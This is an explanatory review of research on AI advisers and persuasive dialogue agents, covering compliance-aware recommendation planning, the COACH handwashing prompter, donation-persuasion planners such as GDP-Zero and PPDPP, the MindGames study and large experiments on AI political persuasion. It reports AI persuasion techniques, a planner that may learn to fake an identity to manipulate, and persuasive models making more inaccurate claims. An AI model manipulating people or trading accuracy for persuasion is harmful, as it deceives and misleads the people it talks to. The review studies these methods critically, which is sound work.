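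They tested the idea on a version of the game Flappy Bird, in which a player steers a bird past walls and collects stars. One simulated player chased stars and the other avoided walls, and both followed most advice 90% of the time. The adviser concentrated its advice where each player's habits would do the most harm, so it said little to the star-chaser in the part of the course that was nearly all stars, and little to the cautious player in the part that was nearly all walls.

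Advice can also backfire in Chen, Li and colleagues' model. Here θ is the total chance that the person takes the advised action, and someone who rejects the advice always does something else. If a player would make the right move 95% of the time unprompted but follows advice 90% of the time, advising that move lowers the chance to 90%. In Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's model, a person who ignores the advice may still do the right thing out of habit, so the same advice would raise the chance to 99.5%. The first model is probably more accurate for someone who resents the advice, and the second for someone who didn't notice it.

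A single adherence level also assumes that people are equally likely to follow any advice. McLaughlin and Sinchaisri, in *Managing Human Agents with Compliance-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, replace it with a function that gives the probability that a person will follow each recommendation, given what they were inclined to do and everything that has happened so far. An adviser may then do best by recommending something other than the best action. Suppose the best action is worth 10 points and people follow that advice 20% of the time, while the second-best is worth 8 and people follow it 70% of the time. When they ignore the advice, they take their usual action, which is worth 2. Recommending the best action yields 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6 points on average, while recommending the second-best yields 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 2 = 6.2.

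McLaughlin and Sinchaisri estimate this function separately from the effects of people's actions. A company can then evaluate new ways of giving advice before using them, without relearning how, say, its warehouses work. This separation assumes that recommendations affect outcomes only through what people do. That is reasonable for advice on how much inventory to order, but less so for a reminder that wakes someone up, which disturbs them even if they ignore it.

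### Changing the reasons for non-compliance

These planners mostly work around people's habits. *Reinforcement Learning Interventions on Boundedly Rational Human Agents in Frictionful Tasks* (Nofshin, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that tries to change the causes of those habits. The framework, behaviour-model reinforcement learning, is for tasks such as physiotherapy that take effort now but bring benefits much later. It models the person as a planner who weighs discomfort against the goal but may discount the future too heavily or find the exercises too unpleasant. The agent can ask the person to imagine the future as if it were the present, which should make them more patient, or offer something like a badge to offset the discomfort. The agent incurs a penalty for each intervention, and the effect lasts only one step.

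In a simplified version, suppose reaching the goal is worth 10 points, each session causes 1 point of discomfort, skipping is worth nothing, and the person's discount factor is 0.5. With one session to go, carrying on is worth 10 × 0.5 − 1 = 4 points. With two to go it is worth 1 point, and with three to go it is worth −0.5, so the person would give up. If the agent raised the discount factor to 0.7, carrying on with three to go would be worth 1.2 points, and if it halved the discomfort instead, 0.4. Either change would get the person through that session, and they would then finish without help. If each session caused 3 points of discomfort, neither change would be enough with three sessions to go, and the agent would do better to save its effort.

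An agent can't easily tell which cause is at work. Nofshin notes in a later summary that someone who discounts the future heavily and someone who sees little value in the goal may skip exactly the same sessions. Imagining the future might help only the first person. Observing people in several settings can help separate the causes, but an app has only tens or hundreds of interactions with each user. In simulations, an agent with a small model of the person learned good interventions fastest. A study with language learners was still under way in 2025.

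An agent using this framework may also treat a good reason for ignoring advice as a fault. The framework assumes that people see their situation accurately and go wrong only in how they weigh burdens and rewards. If the woman skips her tablet because it makes her dizzy, the agent might count the dizziness as a burden and offer her a badge for putting up with it. An adviser that worked around her behaviour would at least not interfere with her decision.

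### Choosing whom to call

All these advisers talk to one person at a time. A health service with thousands of patients and a few staff also has to choose whom to contact. The Indian non-profit ARMMAN runs mMitra, a free programme that sends automated voice messages about health to pregnant women and new mothers. Many stop listening. A call from a health worker can bring some back, but according to *Selective Intervention Planning using Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021), ARMMAN often can't call every woman its models flag as likely to drop out.

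SAHELI chooses which mothers the health workers should call. It models each mother as a Markov decision process with two states, listening and not listening, in which a call changes her chances of listening later. The overall problem is a "restless" bandit because mothers can also start or stop listening without being called.

To rank mothers, the health worker needs to know how long a call's effect lasts as well as its uplift in the first week. Suppose a call raises one mother's chance of listening next week by 30 percentage points, but only a fifth of that gain carries over to each following week. The call produces 0.3 + 0.06 + 0.012 + … = 0.375 extra weeks of listening. If a call to another mother adds only 20 points but four-fifths of the gain carries over, it produces 0.2 + 0.16 + 0.128 + … = 1 extra week, so the health worker should call the second mother. In practice, these carry-over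 rates are hard to estimate, and *Preliminary Study of the Impact of AI-Based Interventions* (2024) calls this a fundamental challenge for the project.

SAHELI went into use in April 2022, and *Decisions and Deployment* (2026), its developers' account of the project's first five years, reports that more than 350,000 mothers have benefited. It is a rare case of this kind of planning being used at scale outside a simulation. But as *Preliminary Study* notes, the developers had until then measured its success by how much mothers listened. An earlier randomised trial gives some reason to think that listening matters, since it found that mMitra's calls improved mothers' knowledge of infant care and their babies' birth weight. However, that trial tested the messages, not SAHELI's choice of whom to call. Mothers who start listening again after a health worker calls may gain more or less from the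 messages than those who listen anyway.

### Better outcomes or more adherence

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet state that they aim to get better results from existing adherence, not to increase adherence for its own sake. But they also prove that the best achievable return never falls as the adherence level θ rises, and conclude that trying to increase compliance is always beneficial, so the two aims can coincide.

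In the doctor example, however, raising adherence from 50% to 80% gains nothing, because the best advice at both levels is to carry on as usual. Raising it from 90% to 100% gains 0.05 points. If the adviser recommends the new policy regardless of adherence, raising adherence from zero to 40% makes patients worse off. The proof also assumes that the adviser's rewards are the right ones, and it leaves out any downsides of what the adviser does to win people over.

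More adherence today can also lead to worse decisions later. McLaughlin and Sinchaisri argue that people may follow precise instructions more often than broader guidance, but learn less from them and be left unable to decide well without the algorithm. Which kind of advice is better depends on how long the person will have the adviser.

An adviser could easily reach 100% adherence by recommending that doctors keep prescribing the drug they already use. Adherence is still a tempting target for designers because they can measure it within days, whereas a patient's recovery may take months to show.

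## How do agents plan a conversation meant to assist or persuade?

The advisers in the previous section chose what to recommend, but not how to say it. In a conversation, an agent can hint, explain, ask a question or drop the subject, and use the person's replies to decide what to say next. Researchers have studied how to plan such conversations in two settings: helping people with dementia finish a task and asking strangers for money.

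### Prompting someone through a task

The COACH system helps people with dementia wash their hands. A camera above the sink tracks their hands and the towel. At any moment, the system can wait, play a prompt or call a carer. The briefest prompt names only the next step, a more specific one adds details such as where the soap is, and the most specific adds a video.

Hoey, Poupart and colleagues (2009), in *Automated Handwashing Assistance For Persons With Dementia Using Video*, describe the planner, a POMDP with 207,360 states. Each state records how far the handwashing has got and what the hands are doing. It also includes three facts about the person that the camera can't see:

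- their level of dementia, which the system estimates over many days
- their responsiveness, meaning which kind of prompt they act on, if any, which can change from day to day
- whether they are aware of what they are doing, which can change within a single handwash.

If the person hasn't moved for a long time, the system raises its estimate of the chance that they have lost track. It also accounts for how its own prompts affect what the person does. If someone's hands leave the tap without a prompt, the water is probably on, but if the system has just prompted them to use the soap, they may have followed the prompt before turning the water on.

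The agent receives a large reward when the person finishes the task and a penalty for every prompt. The penalty is larger for specific prompts, because they can make people feel less independent, and for prompts to someone who already knows what to do. Prompting twice in a row adds a further penalty. Calling the carer carries a large penalty if the person is aware or responsive, since they could probably have managed without help from the carer.

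Mihailidis, Boger and colleagues (2008), in *The COACH prompting system to assist older adults with dementia through handwashing*, tested COACH with six people in a Toronto care home. Each person washed their hands once every weekday for eight weeks, alternating every two weeks between a carer's help and COACH. With COACH, the five people with moderate dementia completed an average of 4.9 of the five steps without human help, up from 4.4 without it, and needed about 60% fewer interactions with the carer. The sixth person, who had severe dementia, also completed more steps without human help, but needed the carer just as often.

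It isn't clear how much of this improvement came from the prompts. COACH gave about 300 prompts, half of them when the person had made no mistake. People ignored 253 and completed a step in response to only 30. The five people with moderate dementia completed roughly 45 more steps without human help in the COACH weeks than in the other weeks, but only 25 of their steps followed a prompt.

The carer also behaved differently. Without COACH, she helped whenever she thought it necessary. With COACH, she watched from the hallway and stepped in only if the system called her or the person's wellbeing required it. Some people may have done more for themselves because nobody was there to help. Mihailidis and colleagues note that performance fell when they removed COACH and recovered when they brought it back, but the carer resumed helping and stepped back at the same times. A condition in which she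 stood back without COACH running would have separated the effect of the system from the effect of her absence.

One woman regularly skipped the soap and ignored COACH's prompts to use it, but responded when the carer asked. For her, the best plan is probably to call the carer early. But someone who has already used the soap is right to ignore a prompt to use it, and an agent that treated this as a refusal would wrongly conclude that the person was unresponsive. The soap step accounted for 159 of the 253 ignored prompts and 107 of the 152 unnecessary ones.

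People may also ignore a prompt because of its tone. *Monte-Carlo Planning for Socially Aligned Agents using Bayesian Affect Control Theory* (Asghar and Hoey, 2015) describes BayesAct, a planning model that is meant to account for this. It builds on a sociological theory that people want events to fit their sense of who everyone is. The theory rates identities and actions on three scales, from −4.3 to 4.3, for how good, powerful and active they seem. English speakers rate a professor at 1.7 for goodness, 1.8 for power and 0.5 for activity, and a student at 1.8, 0.7 and 1.2. "Deflection" is the weighted sum of squared differences between these usual ratings and the impression an event creates.

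Suppose a curt order makes a retired professor with dementia seem 0.7, 0.3 and 0.5. With equal weights, her part of the deflection is 1² + 1.5² + 0² = 3.25. If a polite suggestion makes her seem 1.7, 1.3 and 0.5, her part is 0.5² = 0.25. The theory therefore predicts that she will find the suggestion less unpleasant. The agent can't observe how she sees herself, so it infers this from her behavior.

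An agent with enough computing time can also plan beyond these social norms. Asghar and Hoey point out that it may then learn to fake an identity to get the response that identity brings, which they describe as manipulation. They tested their planner only in simulations of an assistive device for people with dementia, so the results don't show that a better-judged tone makes real people more likely to comply.

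Agents can plan some conversations without estimating how willing the other person is. *Planning for Goal-Oriented Dialogue Systems* (Muise, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2019) describes a planner for business chatbots. When the chatbot asks where a customer is going, for example, the customer may name a place, cancel the trip or say something the system doesn't recognise. The planner prepares for each kind of reply without estimating how likely it is. This works well when the customer already wants what the chatbot offers, but less well when an agent asks for something the other person may not want to give.

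### Asking for a donation

Many researchers test persuasive agents on a task from *Persuasion for Good* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2019). Wang and colleagues paired online workers and randomly assigned one in each pair to persuade the other to donate part of their pay to Save the Children. The pairs had 1,017 typed conversations, and 54% of the people being persuaded gave something.

In 300 of the conversations, researchers labelled the persuaders' sentences with ten strategies. Seven are appeals: logic, emotion, the charity's credibility, making a small request first, the persuader's own donation, a personal story, and information about how to donate. The other three are questions about whether the person knows the charity, what they think of it, and their own experience. Credibility appeals were the most common.

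Explaining how to donate was the only strategy with a significant positive link to donating. Wang and colleagues caution that people who had already decided to give may have asked for that information. Persuaders chose their strategies during the conversation, so the data can't show whether a strategy works or whether people use it when they are already succeeding.

Before the conversation, participants answered questionnaires that produced 23 scores for personality, values and decision style. More agreeable people, and those who cared more about others, were more likely to donate. Emotional appeals were linked to more donations among extroverts, as were personal questions among people who scored higher on neuroticism. But testing ten strategies against 23 scores means testing 230 combinations, and about 11 would pass the usual 5% significance test by chance. Wang and colleagues also warn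 against reading too much into these patterns.

People didn't always keep their word. Of the 236 who agreed to donate in the labelled conversations, 88 gave nothing and 22 gave less than they had promised. (The paper gives the first figure as 43%, but 88 of 236 is 37%.)

### Choosing the next strategy

The simplest planner predicts which strategy a human persuader would use next, then uses it. *Prompt-Based Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Goal-oriented Dialogue Policy Planning* (Yu, Chen and Yu, 2023) found that models trained to make this prediction were right at most 18–25% of the time on the donation task. Wang and colleagues' classifier reached about 75%, but it had the easier task of labelling sentences that people had already written. Persuaders differ in which strategy they would use next, so there is often no single right answer to predict, and even a perfect predictor would choose no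 better than the people it copied.

GDP-Zero, the planner that Yu and colleagues built instead, needs no training. It has a language model imagine how the conversation might continue, and repeats four steps:

1. Choose a strategy to explore.
2. Write what the persuader might say and how the target, the person being persuaded, might reply.
3. Ask the imagined target about donating, and generate ten answers. Each scores −1 for a refusal, −0.5 for a negative reaction, 0 for a neutral one, 0.5 for a positive one and 1 for a donation.
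4. Use the average of those scores to update the strategy's record.

When the searches are finished, the agent uses the strategy it has explored most often. In step 1, it picks the strategy with the highest value of

average score + √(all searches so far) / (1 + searches of this strategy).

The second term is a bonus for strategies the agent has explored less. Suppose the target says she would like to help but wonders where the money goes. The agent is considering three strategies and has done six searches.

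| Strategy | Searches | Average score | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility appeal | 3 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 1.01 |
| Emotional appeal | 2 | 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Ask for a donation | 1 | −0.20 | 1.22 | **1.02** |

Asking for a donation has the worst average, but the agent explores it next because it has searched that strategy only once. Suppose the ten imagined answers are two donations, three positive reactions, three neutral ones and two negative ones. Their average is (2 + 1.5 + 0 − 1)/10 = 0.25, which raises the strategy's average to (−0.20 + 0.25)/2 = 0.025. But its bonus shrinks, so its total falls to 0.91 and the agent returns to the credibility appeal.

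If each of the next three searches matches the current average for its strategy, the credibility appeal finishes with four searches and the others with three each, so the agent chooses the credibility appeal by a margin of one search.

A search can look several turns ahead, but if the agent imagines an unlikely reply, it could misjudge everything that follows. GDP-Zero therefore keeps up to three versions of each exchange and samples among them.

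More searching improved GDP-Zero's replies but took much longer. ChatGPT, acting as judge, chose them over replies from ChatGPT without planning only 51% of the time when GDP-Zero ran ten searches per turn, and 59% of the time when it ran 50. With 50 searches, each turn took more than twelve minutes. The judge also tended to choose longer replies.

Yu and colleagues then had people talk to the chatbots, with GDP-Zero running ten searches per turn over seven possible actions. People rated GDP-Zero as more convincing and less manipulative than ChatGPT without planning. On average, they put their probability of donating at 0.79 after talking to GDP-Zero and 0.73 after talking to ChatGPT. These figures come from survey answers, not actual donations, and with only 40 and 35 people in the two groups, the six-point difference has a margin of error of about 17 points.

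### Learning from simulated conversations

GDP-Zero starts a new search at every turn. An agent can instead do most of its planning in advance by practising on simulated users, programs that stand in for people. *Plug-and-Play Policy Planner for Large Language Model Powered Dialogue Agents* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses a small language model called PPDPP to choose the strategy and ChatGPT to write the reply. PPDPP first learns from labelled human conversations, then practises through reinforcement learning, which makes it more likely to choose strategies that lead to high scores. In the practice conversations, one copy of ChatGPT plays the agent, a second plays the user, and a third judges whether the agent has reached its goal.

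The agent loses 0.1 points for each turn before the conversation's last, which encourages it to be quick. If success is worth 1 point, an agent that succeeds on the fourth turn earns 0.7, and one that succeeds on the eighth, the last allowed, earns 0.3.

Deng and colleagues tested PPDPP on bargaining, emotional support and tutoring, but not on the donation task. Reinforcement learning raised the success rate from 73% to 85% in emotional support and from 80% to 84% in tutoring. In bargaining, where PPDPP guided the buyer, reinforcement learning led to better prices but fewer deals (61%, down from 66%).

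In the deals the agent did reach, the average price was about 34% of the way from the seller's target to the buyer's before reinforcement learning, and about 55% afterwards. If the seller wanted $100 and the buyer wanted to pay $60, the average price would fall from about $86 to $78. Deng and colleagues expected the loss of deals, because sellers are less willing to agree when a buyer pushes for a lower price. The agent's reward counted only the buyer's gain.

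A designer can reward other qualities too. *The Future of Cognitive Strategy-enhanced Persuasive Dialogue Agents* (2024), a survey of the field, describes a persuader with separate rewards for persuasion, emotion, coherence, avoiding repetition, and politeness that suits the strategy. The designer then has to decide how much persuasion to give up for, say, politeness.

### Working out what the target believes

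An agent that has chosen a strategy such as "logical appeal" still has to decide which reasons to give. Anthony Hunter, a computer scientist at University College London, and colleagues have developed ways to choose individual arguments. The agent has a map of which claims count against which others, and an estimate of how likely the target is to believe each claim. It uses these to find the argument most likely to change the target's view.

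Suppose a reminder agent estimates a 95% chance that the woman already believes her tablet prevents strokes, and an 80% chance that she believes it makes her dizzy. Telling her that it prevents strokes would probably add nothing. The dizziness is more likely the obstacle, so the agent would do better to suggest that she ask her pharmacist about it. The method's main weakness is that someone has to draw the map in advance, and the woman may have an objection that isn't on it.

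Newer agents use a language model to infer what the target thinks from the conversation. *Think Thrice Before You Speak* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites ToMAP, a 2025 system that simulates the target's likely rebuttals and attitudes. The paper's own method follows a theory that beliefs lead to desires, desires to intentions, and intentions to actions. The agent sees only what the target says, so it works backwards. It summarises the latest exchange as a stand-in for the target's intention, then infers the desire, the beliefs behind it and the best strategy.

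At each stage, the agent looks up similar past conversations in which annotators have labelled these states. To infer desire, it gives equal weight to the language model's guess and the labels from the five closest matches. Suppose the model estimates a 30% chance that the target is unwilling, a 60% chance that they are hesitant and a 10% chance that they are willing. If four of the five matches are labelled unwilling and one is labelled hesitant, the combined figures are 55%, 40% and 5%, so the agent concludes that the target is unwilling.

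Ma and colleagues added the method to Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and compared the resulting model with GPT-5, which was then a much stronger general model.

| Correct predictions | Qwen3-8B alone | Qwen3-8B with the method | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desire | 50.4% | 72.8% | 71.6% |
| Beliefs | 38.6% | 54.6% | 21.8% |
| Next strategy | 21.4% | 39.8% | 22.8% |

The gain over GPT-5 on beliefs is 32.8 percentage points, although the paper's abstract says 22.8. This gain probably overstates how much better the agent understands people. Qwen3-8B beat GPT-5 on beliefs even without the method, which suggests that the test partly measures how well a model matches the annotators' way of describing beliefs, and the method supplies examples of those descriptions. The test also counts a strategy as correct if it matches the label for what the persuader in the dataset did next, which may not have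 been the best choice.

Ma and colleagues also had six volunteers play the target in conversations on topics they chose themselves. Five graduate students judged the new agent's replies more persuasive than GPT-5's in 43% of comparisons and less persuasive in 26%. When GPT-5 reasoned step by step before replying, the figures were 43% and 36%. The study didn't measure whether the volunteers acted differently afterwards.

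### Do simulated users behave like people?

Most of these results depend on language models that play the user, judge the conversation, or both. Deng and colleagues checked only whether their simulated users' replies sounded natural and fitted their assigned role. In longer conversations, annotators found ChatGPT's replies more natural than real people's 36% of the time and less natural 18%. But a simulated user can sound natural and still give in too easily, and neither Deng and colleagues nor Yu and colleagues compared how often simulated users and real people refuse.

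Some indirect evidence suggests that simulated users are too agreeable. When Deng and colleagues tried different language models as the buyer, ChatGPT reached more deals than two open models but got worse prices, and they concluded that it was more inclined to compromise. ChatGPT also played all the sellers, so they may have been too willing to compromise as well. This compares ChatGPT with other models rather than with people, so it doesn't show how much the simulated sellers differ from real ones.

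Simulated users also have no money to lose by agreeing to donate. GDP-Zero gives their agreement the full score of 1, but in Wang and colleagues' data, 37% of the people who agreed gave nothing. If GDP-Zero scored those broken promises as refusals (−1), the average agreement would be worth 0.63 × 1 + 0.37 × (−1) = 0.26.

Simulations may also fail to capture how individuals differ. In Peng and colleagues' study, described earlier, language models given hundreds of a person's answers still predicted that person's new answers poorly. A planner that practises on such simulations could learn to tailor its strategy to differences that real people don't have.

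Training an agent with an overly agreeable simulator can produce the wrong policy as well as an inflated score. Suppose the agent can ask for a donation immediately or spend two turns answering questions first. As in PPDPP, agreement earns 1 point and each extra turn subtracts 0.1.

| | Agree if asked immediately | Agree after two turns | Points if asked immediately | Points after two turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
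| Simulated users | 60% | 70% | **0.6** | 0.5 |
| Real people | 20% | 50% | 0.2 | **0.3** |

In training with the simulator, the agent learns to make its request immediately. Only 20% of real people would agree to that, compared with 50% if the agent answered their questions first. More training on the same simulator wouldn't fix this, because making the request immediately is the best policy in the simulator.

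A designer could train the agent on simulated users with different levels of resistance and choose a policy that still works with the most resistant ones. This resembles Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's advice to plan for the lowest plausible adherence level. As a basic check on the simulator, the designer could compare it with the recorded donation conversations, in which 46% of the people being persuaded gave nothing. If nearly every simulated user donates to a similar persuader, the simulator is too agreeable.

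## Does knowing the person make an AI more persuasive?

Some planners infer a target's beliefs and desires on the assumption that knowing them makes an agent more persuasive. Some researchers have tested this by checking whether a model can find out what a target knows and wants, and use it to change the target's choice. Others have given a model facts about a person and measured whether this made its arguments more persuasive.

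### A game that requires knowing the target

In MindGames, an online game, a persuader tries to get another player to choose one of three policy proposals. Moore, Cooper and colleagues designed the game for *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (2025) because most theory-of-mind tests require only a prediction, such as where a girl will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away. A model might pass such a test by recognising a familiar kind of story, but in MindGames it has to change what the other player thinks.

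Suppose a persuader wants a target to choose proposal A from three AI policy proposals. Each proposal affects safety, speed of development and public trust, so there are nine facts to know. The persuader knows all nine, but the target knows only five. The target likes public trust, dislikes speed and doesn't care about safety. It gives a proposal one point for each effect it likes and subtracts one for each effect it dislikes.

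| Proposal | Target's score at the start | After learning that A slows development and C speeds it up | After learning everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | **1** | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | **2** |
| C | **1** | 0 | 0 |

The target starts out preferring C. Two of the missing facts would move it to A, but the other two, about B, would move it to B. The persuader therefore has to reveal only the right facts.

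In this version the target is a program that always chooses the proposal with the highest score. It accepts everything the persuader tells it and reveals its information and preferences only if asked. The persuader can't lie, and emotional appeals have no effect. In the "revealed" condition, the persuader can see the target's information and preferences, so one message is enough to win. In the "hidden" condition, the persuader has to ask for them.

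A persuader who reveals *n* facts at random, possibly repeating some, wins with probability

(7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ].

The first factor is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts, and the second is the chance that both helpful ones then come up. Their product is highest at six facts, where it is 0.22 × 0.34, or about 7.5%.

The 124 human persuaders won 29% of hidden games and 22% of revealed ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview won 78% of revealed games but only between 10% and 18% of hidden ones (the paper's figures are inconsistent). Its hidden-game result was not significantly better than the 10% that Moore and colleagues assumed a persuader could win by luck.

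The model's main problem was that it didn't ask what the target knew and wanted. People asked about all of it in about 40% of games, while no model did so in more than 23%. The model's first message also revealed an average of 2.3 facts, compared with 0.5 for people.

o1-preview did better after some changes to its instructions. A hint that it might want to ask questions didn't help much, but an example of a successful game raised its success rate in hidden games to 60%. When it had to choose between asking and telling at every turn, it won 80%. These figures come from only 20 games each, but they suggest that o1-preview could use the answers once its instructions got it to ask. A designer could build that step into an agent, but it might not be enough for weaker models, which asked more questions under the new instructions and still won no more often.

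### Persuading people without asking what they think

Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, repeated the game with o3, a later OpenAI model, and then with human targets in place of the program. In one experiment, the targets played a role, with assigned preferences and a one-dollar bonus for choosing the proposal that suited those preferences best. In another, they used their own preferences, which the researchers had estimated from a survey. The targets did not know during the game whether the persuader was a person or o3.

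| Target | Persuader | Hidden | Revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | People | 29% | 22% |
| Program | o3 | 6% | 65% |
| People with assigned preferences | People | 34% | 35% |
| People with assigned preferences | o3 | 51% | 66% |
| People with their own preferences | People | 37% | 54% |
| People with their own preferences | o3 | 43% | 94% |

In hidden games, o3 did no better than chance against the program but won half the time against people with assigned preferences, while asking them fewer than one question every two games. With human targets, it was significantly more successful than human persuaders in revealed games, but its leads in hidden games could be due to chance.

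Moore and colleagues attribute much of the change to the targets. People volunteer information about what they want, for example by asking which plan is best for the environment. They may also go along with a persuader when two proposals seem equally good, whereas the program always kept its original choice. And they can change what they value. In one conversation, o3 argued that tight safety controls often hide problems, an argument that would have had no effect on the program.

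In hidden games against people with their own preferences, o3 also revealed more facts than human persuaders did, about five per game compared with 2.6. To check whether o3 had picked the right facts, Moore and colleagues worked out what the program would have chosen after each role-play conversation. In hidden games, o3 would have persuaded the program only 2% of the time, compared with 51% for the people playing the role. So o3 mostly persuaded people by some means other than finding the facts that mattered to them.

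This didn't make the role-playing targets worse off. They almost never chose a proposal that suited their assigned preferences less than the one the program would have chosen, and in 19% of games they chose a better one. The game sometimes had an option that was good for both sides, and people were more willing than the program to take it.

The experiments with people have two weaknesses. Moore and colleagues excluded about half of the completed role-play games, and about 60% of the completed games that used people's own preferences, because the target's first choice didn't match their preferences. The 94% figure therefore comes from only 18 games. The experiments also lacked a control group of people who reconsidered their choice without a persuader. Some would probably have switched anyway, so the 7.5% chance of persuading the program by luck is too low a baseline for people. The comparison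 between o3 and human persuaders is more informative, although the humans were online workers, not professionals.

The results show that an AI can persuade people without working out what they think, but knowing what they think may still help. When o3 could see the target's preferences and knowledge, its success rate rose from 51% to 66% in the role-play and from 43% to 94% when people used their own preferences. The smaller rise could be due to chance. The larger one is based on 41 games and is no longer statistically significant under looser exclusion rules. If the larger rise is real, it shows the benefit of knowing exactly what a decision depends on, which is much more than most personal data would reveal. These results are also for a model from April 2025, and more capable models may be better at asking people what they know and want.

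### What changed opinions in a much larger experiment

A far larger set of experiments tested personalisation directly. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 adults in the UK talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political positions. The model tried to persuade them of the position in conversations averaging nine minutes. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared their final ratings with those of people who had no such conversation.

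| Change | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.43 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Choosing each reply with a persuasion predictor, open models | 2.32 |
| The same, leading commercial models | 0.63 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, probably the same size | 3.50 |

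Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalisation made AI models about 5% more persuasive. Without personal information, the models moved people's ratings by 8.5 points, and personalisation added about 0.4 points. The study tried three methods, none of which added more than a point. One put the person's initial rating and their written explanation of it into the model's instructions. The other two also used nine facts about the person, such as age, gender and party, one to train the model and the other to choose its replies.

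Bigger models were more persuasive when they had all received the same further training. Size predicted persuasiveness poorly among commercial models, whose developers train them in different ways. The newer version of GPT-4o moved people's opinions by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which are probably larger.

Hackenburg and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the person's mind, much like the compliance estimates described earlier. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest prediction. Choosing replies this way made a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. Training models to imitate about 9,000 successful conversations had no detectable effect.

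The researchers also gave the models one of eight sets of instructions. Telling a model to use facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Two methods that depend more on understanding the other person did worse than the plain instruction: moral reframing, which argues from values the person already holds, and deep canvassing, which draws on the person's own experience. A skilled human canvasser might get better results with these methods.

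The number of checkable claims the models made seems to explain many of these differences. The changes that made models more persuasive usually also led them to make more of these claims, and each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. At that rate, information about the person added about as much persuasion as one and a half extra claims. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion between conditions. People may know little about many of the 707 positions, so a new fact could change their view whatever their age or party. But Hackenburg and colleagues didn't randomly vary the number of claims on its own, so some of the effect could come from other things that changed with it, such as how confident or well organised the replies were.

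The more persuasive models were also less accurate. A language model with web search rated 81% of all claims as accurate, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. The share of accurate claims from the newer GPT-4o fell from 78% to 62% when its instructions emphasised facts. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4. It would make about 22 claims per conversation, of which roughly seven (30%) would be inaccurate, compared with about one in six (16%) in the average condition, which had about six claims per conversation.

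The errors don't seem to make the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. The UK's AI Security Institute, whose staff helped run the experiments, suggests in *How do AI models persuade?* that a model that states many facts may run out of reliable ones and use weaker material.

This makes the method risky for an agent that gives health advice. If the woman with the tablet asks why she needs it, a reply with twenty claims about blood pressure might persuade her, but several of them could be wrong.

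### A smaller trial that seemed to disagree

Some earlier evidence suggested that personal data helped much more. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people in the United States each debated another person or GPT-4 for about ten minutes on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Some opponents received information about the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation.

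With those facts, GPT-4 raised the odds of greater agreement by 81% compared with a human opponent who didn't have them. Without them, it raised the odds by 22%, which could have been due to chance. Human opponents did no better with the facts than without them.

The original paper also reported that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with the facts than without them (*p* = 0.04). This comparison matters most for personalisation, because the 81% figure also includes the effect of replacing a person with GPT-4. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, September 2026) reported that the comparison had been miscalculated. The corrected estimate is a 49% increase in the odds, with a margin of error from a 3% decrease to a 128% increase (*p* = 0.07). The trial therefore still suggests a benefit from personal data but doesn't establish one.

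Both experiments are consistent with a small benefit from knowing the person. Salvi and colleagues had only 150 debates with each version of GPT-4. If people's ratings typically varied by 20 points on a 100-point scale, a trial this size could reliably detect only differences of about 6.5 points or more. Detecting a 0.43-point difference would take about 34,000 people per group.

Personal data may also have been more useful in these debates than in the *Science* experiments, where a model could try one argument after another. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each of the three stages, so it had room for perhaps a few arguments. Choosing the right argument matters more when there is room for only a few. Salvi and colleagues suspect that the personal facts affected which issues GPT-4 raised, since its writing style was much the same with and without them.

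Even without personal data, a model learns about someone during a conversation. In the *Science* experiments, it could read what the person wrote at each turn, so the 0.43 points are only the benefit of extra information. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation with GPT-4o moved people 41% more than a 200-word message from it. Some of this advantage may come from answering people's actual objections, but a conversation also has room for more facts. The advantage may not always appear. *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026) describes research in which neither customised messages nor long conversations did better than a single basic argument.

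### When should personal information help?

Knowing who someone is helps an agent persuade them only if different arguments work best on different people. Suppose half of all voters care most about cost and half about fairness. An argument about cost moves the first group by 10 points and the second by 8, while an argument about fairness moves them by 7 and 9. An agent that uses the cost argument on everyone moves voters by 9 points on average, and matching the argument to the voter raises that to 9.5, so knowing each voter's group adds only half a point.

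If the wrong argument backfires, the cost argument might move the two groups by 10 and −8 points, and the fairness argument by −7 and 9. Using either argument on everyone then gains an average of 1 point, while matching the argument to the group still gains 9.5. MindGames is like this case because a fact that persuades one target can dissuade another. Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest that political arguments are closer to the first case, where what persuades one person tends to persuade others too.

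Reminders probably fall in between. Another reminder does little for a woman who skips her tablet because of dizziness. An agent that knew her reason could do much better, but it wouldn't learn that reason from her age and political views.

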